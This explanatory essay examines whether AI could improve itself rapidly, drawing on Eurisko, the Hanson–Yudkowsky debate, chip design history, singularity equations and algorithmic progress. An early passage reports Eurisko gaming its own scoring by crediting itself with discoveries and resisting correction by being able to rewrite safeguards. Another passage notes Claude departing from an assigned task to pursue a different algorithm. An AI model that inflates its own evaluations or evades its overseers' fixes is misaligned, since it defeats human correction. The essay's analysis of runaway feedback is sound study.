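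Yudkowsky's explanation was that Eurisko lacked "insight", the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of the possibilities in a search. It made changes blindly or by simple rules, and too few of them led to further improvements. This is compatible with Lenat's view, since knowledge helps people ignore bad options. But Yudkowsky dismissed Cyc as a waste of Lenat's time, and one reader of the debate complained that Yudkowsky had not said what was wrong with Lenat's theory.

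One of Eurisko's faults shows how a self-modifying program can interfere with its own correction. A new heuristic quickly received almost the highest possible score for usefulness. Lenat found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't change it. The repair worked partly because Eurisko improved slowly and Lenat was reading its output every day.

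### How good is the evidence about Eurisko?

Almost everything known about Eurisko's performance comes from Lenat. Johnson's article relies heavily on an interview with him and on his papers. The tournament wins were public and show how good the fleets were, but they give little evidence of how much of the design Eurisko did. Lenat's 1983 paper gives totals for the heuristics Eurisko found but doesn't show whether the rate of discovery rose or fell over time. The fall in AM's success rate is the nearest thing to a measurement of one of these programs becoming less productive as it ran.

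Other researchers noticed the problem early. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and why it stopped. Haase was kinder to Lenat in *Discovery Systems* (1987), observing that AI researchers usually abandoned a project after a few examples, while Lenat had at least gone back to find out what was wrong with AM.

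For decades nobody could check Eurisko's results by running the program. Lenat kept the code to himself and later said he had no copy. In late 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer found it in a public archive of old Stanford files, as White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Lenat's files there had been password-protected while he was alive. Another programmer, seveno4, has published a version that runs on modern computers, *EURISKO*. According to a 2024 forum post, *Eurisko lives*, the people restoring the code still planned to release the part that played Traveller. A rerun without Lenat's daily editing would be a much better test of self-improvement than the Traveller tournament was.

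### Buying one bond, or reinvesting

Hanson had opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company that uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the results secret and eventually takes over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who set out in the 1960s to use computer tools to build better ones. Engelbart's team built the first computer mouse and early forms of hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson pointed out that the tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. In the account published by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he argues that this was because a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Tools often help to improve one another, he adds, but these bursts of improvement usually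 run out quickly, and at most three in history have greatly changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had fed too little back into the work of making tools. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he illustrates this with a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends that too. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he had $100,000 in bonds paying 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holdings would grow by 4% a year, and each year's increase would be larger than the last.

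A compiler that compiles itself gets one speedup, which it can't use to produce further speedups. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko and Engelbart had done a little better, because some of their gains helped produce more gains, but the return was too low to keep the process going.

He also suggested telling the two situations apart by giving the system a windfall and seeing whether its later progress speeds up. A self-compiling compiler on a computer ten times as fast would produce the same program in a tenth of the time. A system that could discover new kinds of optimization might use the extra speed to find more of them, and if those also made it better at finding others, it could continue to improve. An AI that speeds up the code for training its successor could be such a system, depending on how much the successor adds. Yudkowsky also applied the windfall test to computer chips, and engineers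 who knew the industry disputed his answer.

Hanson objected to how much Yudkowsky relied on the word "recursion". If it means a loop in which several things help one another grow, many such loops never accelerate. If it means accelerating growth, someone still has to show that a given AI project would have it. He also found Yudkowsky's equations too simple, since they left out factors that even basic economic models of growth include.

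A calculation for the time-limited compiler illustrates Hanson's point. Suppose the first round of improvement always adds 20% of the starting speed, and each later gain is a fixed multiple of the previous one.

| Each gain, compared with the last | Total gain after 10 rounds | Total gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times as large | 25% | 25% |
| 0.9 times as large | 130% | 199% |
| The same size | 200% | 1,000% |
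| 1.1 times as large | 319% | about 23,000% |

In every row each improvement helps produce the next, but the gains get larger only in the last row. After ten rounds, the last three rows are still fairly close together, so someone watching a loop early on could easily mistake one that will fade for one that will take off.

Yudkowsky accepted that most self-improving AIs would flatten out, but he expected such a system either to fizzle or to explode. Steady growth at a pace people could follow would require returns that diminished at exactly the right rate. The table gives this some support, since gains stay constant only if the multiple is exactly one. But gains can also change slowly for many rounds if the multiple is slightly above or below one. People would then have decades to respond if each round takes a year, or days if each takes an hour. One reader of the debate similarly objected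 that the growth rate in Yudkowsky's compound-interest equation can have any value, so there is no sharp line between slow and fast.

Tim Tyler, a programmer who commented on the debate, disagreed that a program either has insight or lacks it. Tyler had worked on refactoring tools, which reorganize a program's code without changing what it does. Such tools embody some understanding of code, and in Tyler's experience they had improved over decades through thousands of tiny steps, with no sudden leaps. On this view, compilers, Eurisko and a future AI programmer are all stages of the same gradual progress. Another reader replied that people had written the code for every step, and that progress might look very different if machines wrote the code, and faster than people could.

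## Chips designed with the help of earlier chips

Computer chips kept improving for decades, and engineers used each generation of computers to help design the next. Chips are therefore one of the longest-running examples of a technology contributing to its own progress, whereas a compiler that compiles itself gets faster once and then stops improving.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are tiny electronic switches, and a chip with more of them can usually do more work. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, described the pattern in 1965 from a handful of data points and expected it to last at least ten more years. According to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), it held for more than fifty years.

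*Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016) lists Intel's main processors up to 1993. The last column gives the doubling time each step implies.

| Processor | Year | Transistors | Doubling time since the previous chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | |
| 8080 | 1974 | 6,000 | 2.2 years |
| 8086 | 1978 | 29,000 | 1.8 years |
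| 80286 | 1982 | 134,000 | 1.8 years |
| 80386 | 1985 | 275,000 | 2.9 years |
| 486 | 1989 | 1.2 million | 1.9 years |
| Pentium | 1993 | 3.1 million | 2.9 years |

The number of transistors grew about 1,350 times in 22 years without a sizable discontinuity. The largest step, from the 8080 to the 8086, took four years, 0.8 years less than it would have taken at the average rate.

Many separate inventions contributed to this steady growth. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) mentions simpler processor designs, circuits that fit more switches into the same space, and copper wiring. Each one roughly multiplied the benefit of the others. The industry may also have smoothed the trend. Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep up with what customers and competitors expected from Moore's law. If so, the curve partly reflects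 how much companies chose to spend and is weaker evidence that chip progress has a natural pace.

A processor's clock speed, the number of basic steps it can take each second, rose from 2 million in the 8080 to 60 million in the Pentium and then to a few billion. It stalled in about 2004, mainly because faster chips ran too hot. Transistor numbers kept growing, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Existing programs no longer sped up automatically with each new generation. Programmers had to divide the work among the cores to get the benefit, which is difficult for many tasks.

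### From a design to a working chip

Engineers first decide what a new chip should do and describe its logic in a special programming language. They simulate this description to look for errors. They turn it into circuits, partly by hand and partly with software, and work out where every transistor and wire will go. They then send the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon, which usually takes about three months for an advanced chip. Engineers then test the first chips, correct the design if necessary and start full production.

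A complex chip usually takes 18 to 24 months to design, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site. The later steps add many more months. Intel took ten months to get the Pentium 4, released in 2000, from the first tape-out to a chip that was ready to ship, its fastest time for a new design of its kind. Intel also introduced a new manufacturing process, with smaller transistors, about every two years. New processes need new equipment and often a new factory, which can take years to build.

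Companies overlap these stages and work on many designs at once, so they can release chips more often than if they finished each project before starting the next. But this doesn't shorten the feedback loop, because engineers can't use a faster computer until somebody has made it.

Gelsinger and colleagues report that simulations of a chip's logic still use more than 80% of the computing in processor design. Engineers simulate chips this heavily because they usually can't repair the circuits after manufacture. Intel's original Pentium had a rare division error that got past the company's checks and caused a business crisis.

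### How much did computers speed up chip design?

By 1966, engineers were using computers built from chips to design more chips. According to the Computer History Museum's *1966*, James Koford's group at IBM was drawing circuits on graphical displays that year, checking them for errors and converting them automatically into manufacturing patterns.

Such tools soon became essential. Lattin (1979), in *VLSI Design Methodology*, warned that a chip with 100,000 transistors would take 60 person-years of work by the methods Intel was using. At that rate, the 1.2 million transistors of the 486 would have taken 720. Intel's team of about a hundred people started in 1986 and finished in 1989, which is at most about 300 person-years. (The comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because part of the 486 was memory, which has a repeating pattern that is easier to lay out.)

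For the 486, Intel used software from the University of California, Berkeley, to turn descriptions of the control logic directly into circuits and layouts. This removed one bottleneck, and on the Pentium the slowest job was then laying out the circuits that handle numbers, which people still designed by hand. With some training and new software, the layout designers tripled their productivity within weeks. Intel's engineers also developed the 486 partly on machines with 386 chips, and the Pentium on machines with 486 chips. They linked Intel's workstations around the world so that idle ones could run simulations.

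Computers could have helped design every chip without much effect on the pace of progress, even though the process certainly looks recursive. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky applied his windfall test to Intel. He asked how much Moore's law would slow down if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they got the speed but couldn't copy the technology.

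Yudkowsky guessed that newer computers sped up chip design "not all that much". A doubling that normally took eighteen months might take nineteen with the old computers and seventeen with the new ones. He assumed that Intel spent far more on salaries and factories than on computers for its engineers, and invited anyone who worked there to correct him.

One reader objected that nobody could simulate the latest experimental chips on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old computers. Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel for several years, explained why this would be hard. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest chain of circuits, and engineers need realistic physical simulations to find that chain and check that they have fixed it. Better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. Software that divides such work among many processors is difficult to write and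 even harder to change. Harris thought progress was roughly proportional to computing power. Yudkowsky answered, "I had no idea they depended so heavily on actual physics simulations".

Figures that Intel published a few months later support Harris's account of how much computing the company needed. *Intel HPC environment for Silicon Design and Key Learnings* (Nallapa, Austin and colleagues, 2009) reported that Intel used about 64,000 servers, 80% of its total, for chip design. Each design needed more than 100,000 simulation jobs a week for several quarters. Computing power was then doubling about every 18 months, or growing roughly a hundredfold in ten years, so Intel would have needed something like six million machines from a decade earlier to match those servers.

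Harris estimated that computers from ten years in the future would let Intel complete design cycles hundreds of times faster. But much of the work on a new manufacturing process consists of physical experiments, and he assumed, conservatively, that these would go no faster. The process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, so Moore's law might hardly change. Intel would instead try many more designs, including radical ones, and get more out of the same number of transistors. Yudkowsky's guess could therefore be about right for the engineers with new computers, though it looks far too low for those with old ones.

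The stall in clock speeds provided a partial test. Yudkowsky asked Harris whether Moore's law should now slow down, since Intel would no longer get the faster individual processors it relied on. Harris replied that programmers had learned to spread well-understood simulations over dozens or hundreds of cores, so Intel could probably keep pace, although completely new kinds of simulation would arrive more slowly. Another reader doubted that this software would improve at just the right rate to keep Moore's law steady, since slow improvement should make progress falter and quick improvement should let Intel speed up by buying more processors. Transistor numbers kept growing, which suggests that the speed of a single processor did not determine the rate of progress, but this doesn't show how Intel would have coped with less computing overall.

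Tim Tyler, the programmer who had worked on refactoring tools, thought the experiment would miss most of the feedback because it gave new computers to Intel alone. Intel's chips also helped people elsewhere write software, design other components and share what they learned, and Intel then used the results. This objection is reasonable, but feedback through the whole economy is also slower, since millions of people first have to buy the computers and do something useful with them.

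Harris also observed that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Each generation of chips provided more computing power, but designing the next one used most of it. Intel's *High-Performance Computing For Silicon Design* describes the computing needed for tape-out as growing exponentially with each new manufacturing process. In a later paper, Intel put its total at more than 360,000 servers, compared with about 80,000 in 2009. Earlier chips did help design later ones, but mainly by keeping progress from slowing down.

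### If the engineers ran on the chips

Throughout this history, the engineers did not think any faster. In about 2001 Yudkowsky asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his graph of Moore's law continued at the same rate even after computers became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because the doubling time had only ever described how fast human engineers worked, and faster engineers should shorten it.

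Ord gives the simplest version of this argument. Suppose AI does all the work of designing better chips, and it runs on those chips. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers now think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The total is four because everything after the first term is a half-size copy of the whole series. If the total is *S*, then *S* = 2 + *S*/2, so *S* = 4. Under this formula, an infinite number of doublings happen within those four years.

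Ord credits the idea to Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI who took part in the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College that launched the field. The original model is more complicated. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing was halving every four years, and that the rate depended on the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, it would halve every two years. If *c* is the size of the whole community compared with its starting size, *x* is the amount of computing a dollar buys, and *m* is annual spending on AI researchers, the model is:

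d*c*/d*t* = *mx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = 0.173*c*

In the first equation, the community grows faster when computing is cheaper, and in the second, computing gets cheaper faster when the community is larger. The number 0.173 makes costs halve every four years if the community stays the same size. Together the equations give infinite growth after a time that depends on spending. If *m* is 1, developers spend enough each year to match the entire human community at the starting price, and Solomonoff calculated that growth becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5.

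Solomonoff didn't expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and that the doubtful assumption here was that costs would keep falling. Past declines had depended on several radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and nobody could be sure the next one would arrive. But he thought the research community could still become at least a hundred times larger within the 11 years.

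Yudkowsky reached a similar result in 2008 by imagining that everyone, including Intel's engineers and customers, ran as software on Intel's chips. Robots would speed up as well, so physical work would keep pace with thought. Let *y* be the amount of time the engineers have experienced. Chip speed grows exponentially with the amount of work they do, so it equals e^*y*, in suitable units. Chip speed also determines how quickly they experience time, which gives

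d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*

To solve this, divide both sides by e^*y* and integrate, which gives −e^(−*y*) = *t* − *C*, where *C* is a constant. Rearranging gives

*y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

As *t* approaches *C*, the quantity in brackets approaches zero and *y* goes to infinity. If the first doubling would take two years at the starting speed, this happens after about 2.9 years. That is sooner than in Ord's version because the engineers benefit from each small improvement immediately, instead of waiting for a complete doubling.

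Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and used it to show what strong feedback would look like. Extra computers had much less effect on the human engineers, but simulated engineers given chips from six doublings in the future would work 64 times as fast. At that speed, a chip manufacturing problem that took them ten years of their own time to solve would delay them by about 57 calendar days.

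Moravec had published the same equation nine years earlier and called its central assumption "surely too optimistic". The assumption is that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by the same amount, but discoveries often replace earlier ones or reduce their value. Moravec therefore tried weaker assumptions. Growth is exponential if computer speed is only proportional to knowledge, but it still becomes infinite at a fixed date if speed is proportional to the square of knowledge.

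In a revised note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) found that any exponent above one is enough to produce a singularity, although it comes later as the exponent approaches one. It comes after one unit of time with an exponent of 2, and after ten with an exponent of 1.1.

Adding up the time each generation takes shows why the threshold is so low. Suppose the first generation takes two years, and doubling the speed of the computers halves the time a generation takes. If the *n*th generation of computers is *n* times as fast as the first, the generations take 2, 1, ⅔ and ½ years, and so on, and the total grows without limit. If it is *n*² times as fast, they take 2, ½, 2/9 and ⅛ years, and so on, and even infinitely many generations take only about 3.3 years in total. The exact threshold is only slightly above the first case. But even below the threshold,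 progress could be too fast for people to follow, since a thousand generations in the first case would take only 15 years.

### A factory that doesn't get faster

These calculations all assume that every part of the work speeds up. Suppose a generation of chips initially takes 12 months to design and 12 months to manufacture, and each generation runs twice as fast as the last. The table shows how long each generation takes if neither stage speeds up, if both take half as long each time, and if only design does.

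| Generations finished | No feedback | Both stages halve | Only design halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 years | 3 years | 3.5 years |
| 3 | 6 years | 3.5 years | 4.75 years |
| 5 | 10 years | 3.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 10 | 20 years | 4.0 years | 12.0 years |
| 20 | 40 years | 4.0 years | 22.0 years |

In the last column, design soon takes almost no time, but manufacturing each generation still takes a year. Progress becomes twice as fast as it was without feedback and then stays at that rate, so growth is exponential again. Ord proves more generally that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks toward zero.

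A fixed delay still allows rapid growth if the delay is short. If manufacturing always took three months instead of twelve, ten generations would take about four and a half years, and the later ones would arrive almost every three months. Chips would be a thousand times as fast by the end. Engineers who needed three months to find and fix a fault would by then have time for only about one correction cycle per generation. Whether slow manufacturing would prevent rapid growth therefore depends on how much of the work stays slow and whether AI could find a faster way to do it.

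An AI could also shorten the factory stage, for example by planning better experiments or controlling faster machines. Yudkowsky assumes this in his scenario, where the engineers have fast robots. Where physical work is the limit, he suggests modeling the speed of sensors and machines instead of the speed of thought. The history of chips provides little evidence about how quickly this equipment could improve, since people designed and ran the factories throughout.

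### More researchers for every doubling

The simple models also assume that each doubling requires the same amount of research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, an increase of more than 6% a year over about 45 years. Moore's law looked steady partly because companies kept hiring more people to maintain it.

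This result has little effect on Ord's example, although people often cite it as evidence against an intelligence explosion. There were about 22 doublings in those 45 years, so each one needed about 14% more research than the one before. In the example, every doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast. The second doubling then takes 1.14 years instead of 1, the third takes 0.65 years instead of 0.5, and the whole series takes about 4.6 years instead of 4. The doubling times would stop shrinking only if each doubling needed at least twice as much research as the last.

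Yudkowsky observes that Intel's investment in research and factories grew exponentially, but the power of its processors grew faster. If computing power had risen only in proportion to the number of employees, Intel would have needed hundreds of millions of them.

The calculation counts only research, though. Companies also spent much more on factories and equipment, and AI researchers who think faster don't automatically provide the money or the machines. If every doubling needs a more expensive factory, the cost could limit progress long before a shortage of ideas does. The time and money that manufacturing takes are therefore a stronger objection to the runaway models than Bloom and colleagues' result.

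### What AI has saved chip designers so far

Chip design involves a lot of work that AI could take over. Huxiu estimates that the industry spends more than $80 billion a year on design labor, and about 53% of semiconductor companies report difficulty hiring engineers who know the most advanced design software. By 2026, AI systems were helping to design circuits, check them and revise them based on test results. OpenAI was also working with Synopsys, a supplier of design software, on models specifically for chip design.

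The most striking example is Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom. Its designers reached tape-out in about nine months, and Huxiu reports that AI is cutting the usual design time of 18 to 24 months to less than a year. This is evidence that design can go faster, but it doesn't show how much of the speedup came from AI. Some of it may have come from the chip being specialized, which can make it simpler than a general-purpose processor, or from an experienced partner reusing parts of earlier designs. A better test would compare similar projects with and without the AI tools.

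Other companies make larger claims. The startup Cognichip says its software can cut design times from months to days (Tom's Hardware, *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*). The established suppliers Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all sell AI agents that they describe as at least partly autonomous. Downing (2026) notes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the companies mean different things by "autonomous" and that older design tools still check the work of all the agents. Many of those tools run the simulations and checks that already took up most of the computing.

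A shortage of data may be another limit. Chip companies keep most real designs private, so AI developers have far fewer examples to learn from than they do for ordinary software. Huxiu expects startups that work inside customers' existing design systems to have an advantage, because they can learn from engineers' corrections.

The complete loop shortens proportionally less than the design stage does. If design falls from 24 months to 12 and the remaining steps still take 12, the time from starting a chip to having it available falls from 36 months to 24. Even if Cognichip's customers could finish a design in a day, they would still wait about a year for the chips.

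## Faster algorithms on the same hardware

A new chip has to be manufactured, but a better algorithm, or step-by-step method for solving a problem, can run on existing computers almost immediately. Compilers make a program a few times faster by carrying out the same method more efficiently. The gain from switching to a better method can be thousands of times larger.

The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, shows how a faster algorithm can reduce the work a computer has to do. A Fourier transform takes a series of measurements, such as a sound recording, and calculates how strong each frequency is. The direct method checks each of *n* measurements against each of *n* frequencies, which takes about *n*² steps. The fast version repeatedly splits the measurements in half until only single measurements remain, then combines the results. There are log₂ *n*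 rounds of combining, and each takes about *n* steps, so the total is about *n* log₂ *n* steps.

| Measurements | Direct method | Fast method | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.05 million steps | 10,240 steps | 102 times |
| 1,048,576 | 1.1 trillion steps | 21 million steps | 52,429 times |

At a billion steps a second, the larger job falls from 18 minutes to a fiftieth of a second. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, the algorithm gives the same speedup as about 13 years of hardware progress on the small job and 31 years on the large one. The jump is therefore larger when people have more data to process.

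### How often algorithms have improved faster than hardware

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) is the broadest study. Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families, groups of algorithms that give exact solutions to the same problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with input size *n*, for example as *n* log *n* instead of *n*². For 110 of the families, they compared the average yearly improvement since 1940 with the growth of processor speed on a standard benchmark.

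| Size of problem (*n*) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

About half of the algorithm families hardly improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Most of the families in that second group began with an algorithm whose running time grew exponentially with the size of the problem, making it too slow for even modest problems, and someone later found an algorithm that avoided this growth.

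The gains also came more abruptly than the yearly averages suggest, since a typical family had only one or two improvements after its first algorithm. One problem in the study is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The obvious method in 1977 took about *n*³ steps. Within two years researchers had cut this to *n*² and then to *n* log *n*, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane cut it to *n*. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillionfold improvement in five years. Hardware would take about 80 years to improve that much at one doubling every two years. Progress on the problem then stopped, because any method has to read all *n* numbers.

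Many other algorithm families may have reached similar limits. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families known by then, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms were already the best possible, and researchers may have used up the easy ideas or moved on to methods that give approximate answers.

Counting steps in this way ignores constants, so a method that takes 4*n* steps counts the same as one that takes *n*. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full number of steps for 65% of the families and found that including the constants made almost no difference. But they warn that the exceptions may be the complicated algorithms whose steps are hardest to count, such as the fastest known methods for multiplying large grids of numbers.

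Katja Grace, who later wrote the AI Impacts survey of technological jumps, found more gradual progress in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013). She examined performance data from areas that include chess, factoring large numbers and linear programming. Better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through small improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve. The two studies probably differ because they measured different things. A working program combines many methods, so a big theoretical advance in one may speed up only part of the job.

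Linear programming has one of the longest records of algorithmic progress. It finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply shops from several warehouses. In 2010 a council of scientists that advises the US president cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a speedup of about 1,000-fold and better algorithms about 43,000-fold, for a total of about 43 million. Robert Bixby, who developed a leading program for such problems, had given a lower estimate in 2002, of about a thousandfold from each. Sherry and Thompson point out that the council generalized from linear programming alone, which may not be typical. Even at the higher figure, the algorithms doubled in speed about once a year, which is fast but would give engineers time to respond.

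### A theoretical break with almost no practical gain

Until October 2026, computer scientists had made little progress in decades on two well-known problems. One is 3SUM, which is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the best methods took about *n*² steps. The other is all-pairs shortest paths, which is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the best methods took about *n*³. Researchers had found small savings on both but had not lowered either exponent.

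Many researchers concluded that nobody could find a substantially faster algorithm. The Computational Complexity blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces its author's reasons, written two years earlier, for believing this about 3SUM. The author cited personal opinion and many people's failed attempts, while admitting that the failures were not mathematical evidence.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had discovered the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had set it to check and improve some cryptographic methods, but it developed the algorithm instead, in a session with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the algorithm.

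The algorithm adapts a 1982 method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The older method calculates every number in the resulting grid, while Claude's version calculates only a chosen fraction and skips the branches of the calculation that affect only the rest. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried something similar with a different multiplication formula, without success.

Researchers had already worked out how to translate 3SUM and shortest paths into a matrix problem of this kind. They did this to show that the matrix problem was hard, since a fast solution to it would also solve 3SUM quickly. When a fast solution appeared, the same translations produced faster algorithms for both problems and many others, including one that biologists use to compare RNA molecules.

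Measured by the exponent, progress had been zero for decades, so no number of years at the old rate equals this jump. The saving on a real list is tiny, though. Ignoring constants, the old method takes more steps than the new one by a factor of

*n*² / *n*^1.9992 = *n*^0.0008

For a billion numbers this is about 1.017, a saving of less than 2%. The new method would halve the work only once the list reached about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also describe the constants as "enormous", so the new method would almost certainly be slower on any list a computer could hold.

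Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists an even smaller gain. The best method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers took about *n* log *n* steps, and AI agents have lowered the power of the logarithm from 1 to 1 minus about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. Gains like this would appear as historic jumps in 2026 on a graph of exponents, but they would not visibly change running times.

### Training AI with less compute

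Researchers usually measure progress in AI software by how much less compute it takes to train a model to the same level of performance. An article from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, collects these estimates. Most concern pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Their central figures range from 3 to 20 times less compute each year, and the margins of error are much wider than that range. The article's own guess for training as a whole is a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

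One way to estimate how fast algorithms improve is to pick a level of performance and plot how much compute models needed to reach it over time. There are so few suitable models that the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Other researchers fit a statistical model to data from many AI systems, but some of these statistical models assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculated that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times lower.

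The Epoch article also asks what could have produced such large gains. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so a tenfold yearly improvement would make the later model's training about a million times more efficient. The designs of the two models don't seem different enough to explain that. Better training data probably accounts for much of it. Developers now filter their data heavily and generate some of it with other models. In an early example, a small model called DistilBERT learned from a larger one and kept 97% of its ability for 3% of the training compute. (That figure leaves out the compute that went into the larger model.)

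In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions responsible for an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. First they trained small models, changing one feature at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements cut the compute by less than half. Together, all the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

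They then compared two designs at a range of sizes. An LSTM, the standard design for language before 2017, reads a text one piece at a time, while a transformer, the design that replaced it, can compare all the pieces at once. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. As with the Fourier transform, the new method's advantage grew with the size of the job.

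Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the amount of compute that developers typically used for notable models in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 times |
| The other innovations they counted | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

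The gains multiply, so it makes sense to compare them in doublings. The two largest changes, whose benefit grows with scale, account for 10.4 of the 11.7 total doublings, or 88%.

The 2023 figures extrapolate to roughly 100,000 times the compute used in the experiments, whose largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). A small error in the LSTM's trend would change the total considerably, although the top two changes still supplied most of the gain when the team varied the difference between the trends by 25% either way. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain the team set out to explain. The Epoch article notes that AI has recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. But the experiments do show directly that the transformer's advantage grows over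 the range tested.

### Why small experiments can mislead

Suppose one new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of three at every scale. Another cuts it by a factor of 1.5 in a small experiment, but its advantage grows with the fourth root of compute. A laboratory that ran only small experiments would choose the first. But at a million times the scale of that experiment, the second would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 47.

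Ideas can also look good in small tests and fail in large ones. Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many that did. Researchers therefore need a lot of compute both to find out which ideas work and to benefit from them.

Measured algorithmic progress can continue even when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same modern design every year with more compute. The design's efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind at larger scales, but it doesn't grow at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Past rates of software progress may therefore have depended on growing compute, which is a reason to doubt that AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could keep up the same pace.

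### Whether one gain helped find the next

Running a fast Fourier transform doesn't help a mathematician invent a faster one, and the same is true of most algorithms in these studies. But faster algorithms could still help indirectly. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson suggested that researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but lack the computing power to explore most of them. If so, anything that lets them run more experiments should speed up discovery. This applies most clearly to AI, where testing a training method means training a model. A method that halves the compute needed for training lets researchers run twice as many tests of the same size.

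The 3SUM result quickly led to other discoveries. Researchers improved on the new algorithm within days, and one team used large groups of AI agents to shorten the explanation of the main step from about 18 pages to 7. Six weeks after the announcement, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different 3SUM algorithm that takes about five pages to explain. The same approach also gave faster ways to check whether five, seven or any larger odd number of values add up to zero, a problem Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open. Claude's algorithm contributed to this work without anyone needing to run it, by showing that a faster method was possible and that skipping unwanted parts of a calculation was a promising way to find one.

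Better training methods have also contributed to later discoveries by making models such as Claude affordable to train. But the 3SUM algorithm doesn't make Claude's successor cheaper to train. To do that, an AI would have to find a training method that still works at full scale, and confirming that it does may take a very large training run.

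## Go and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

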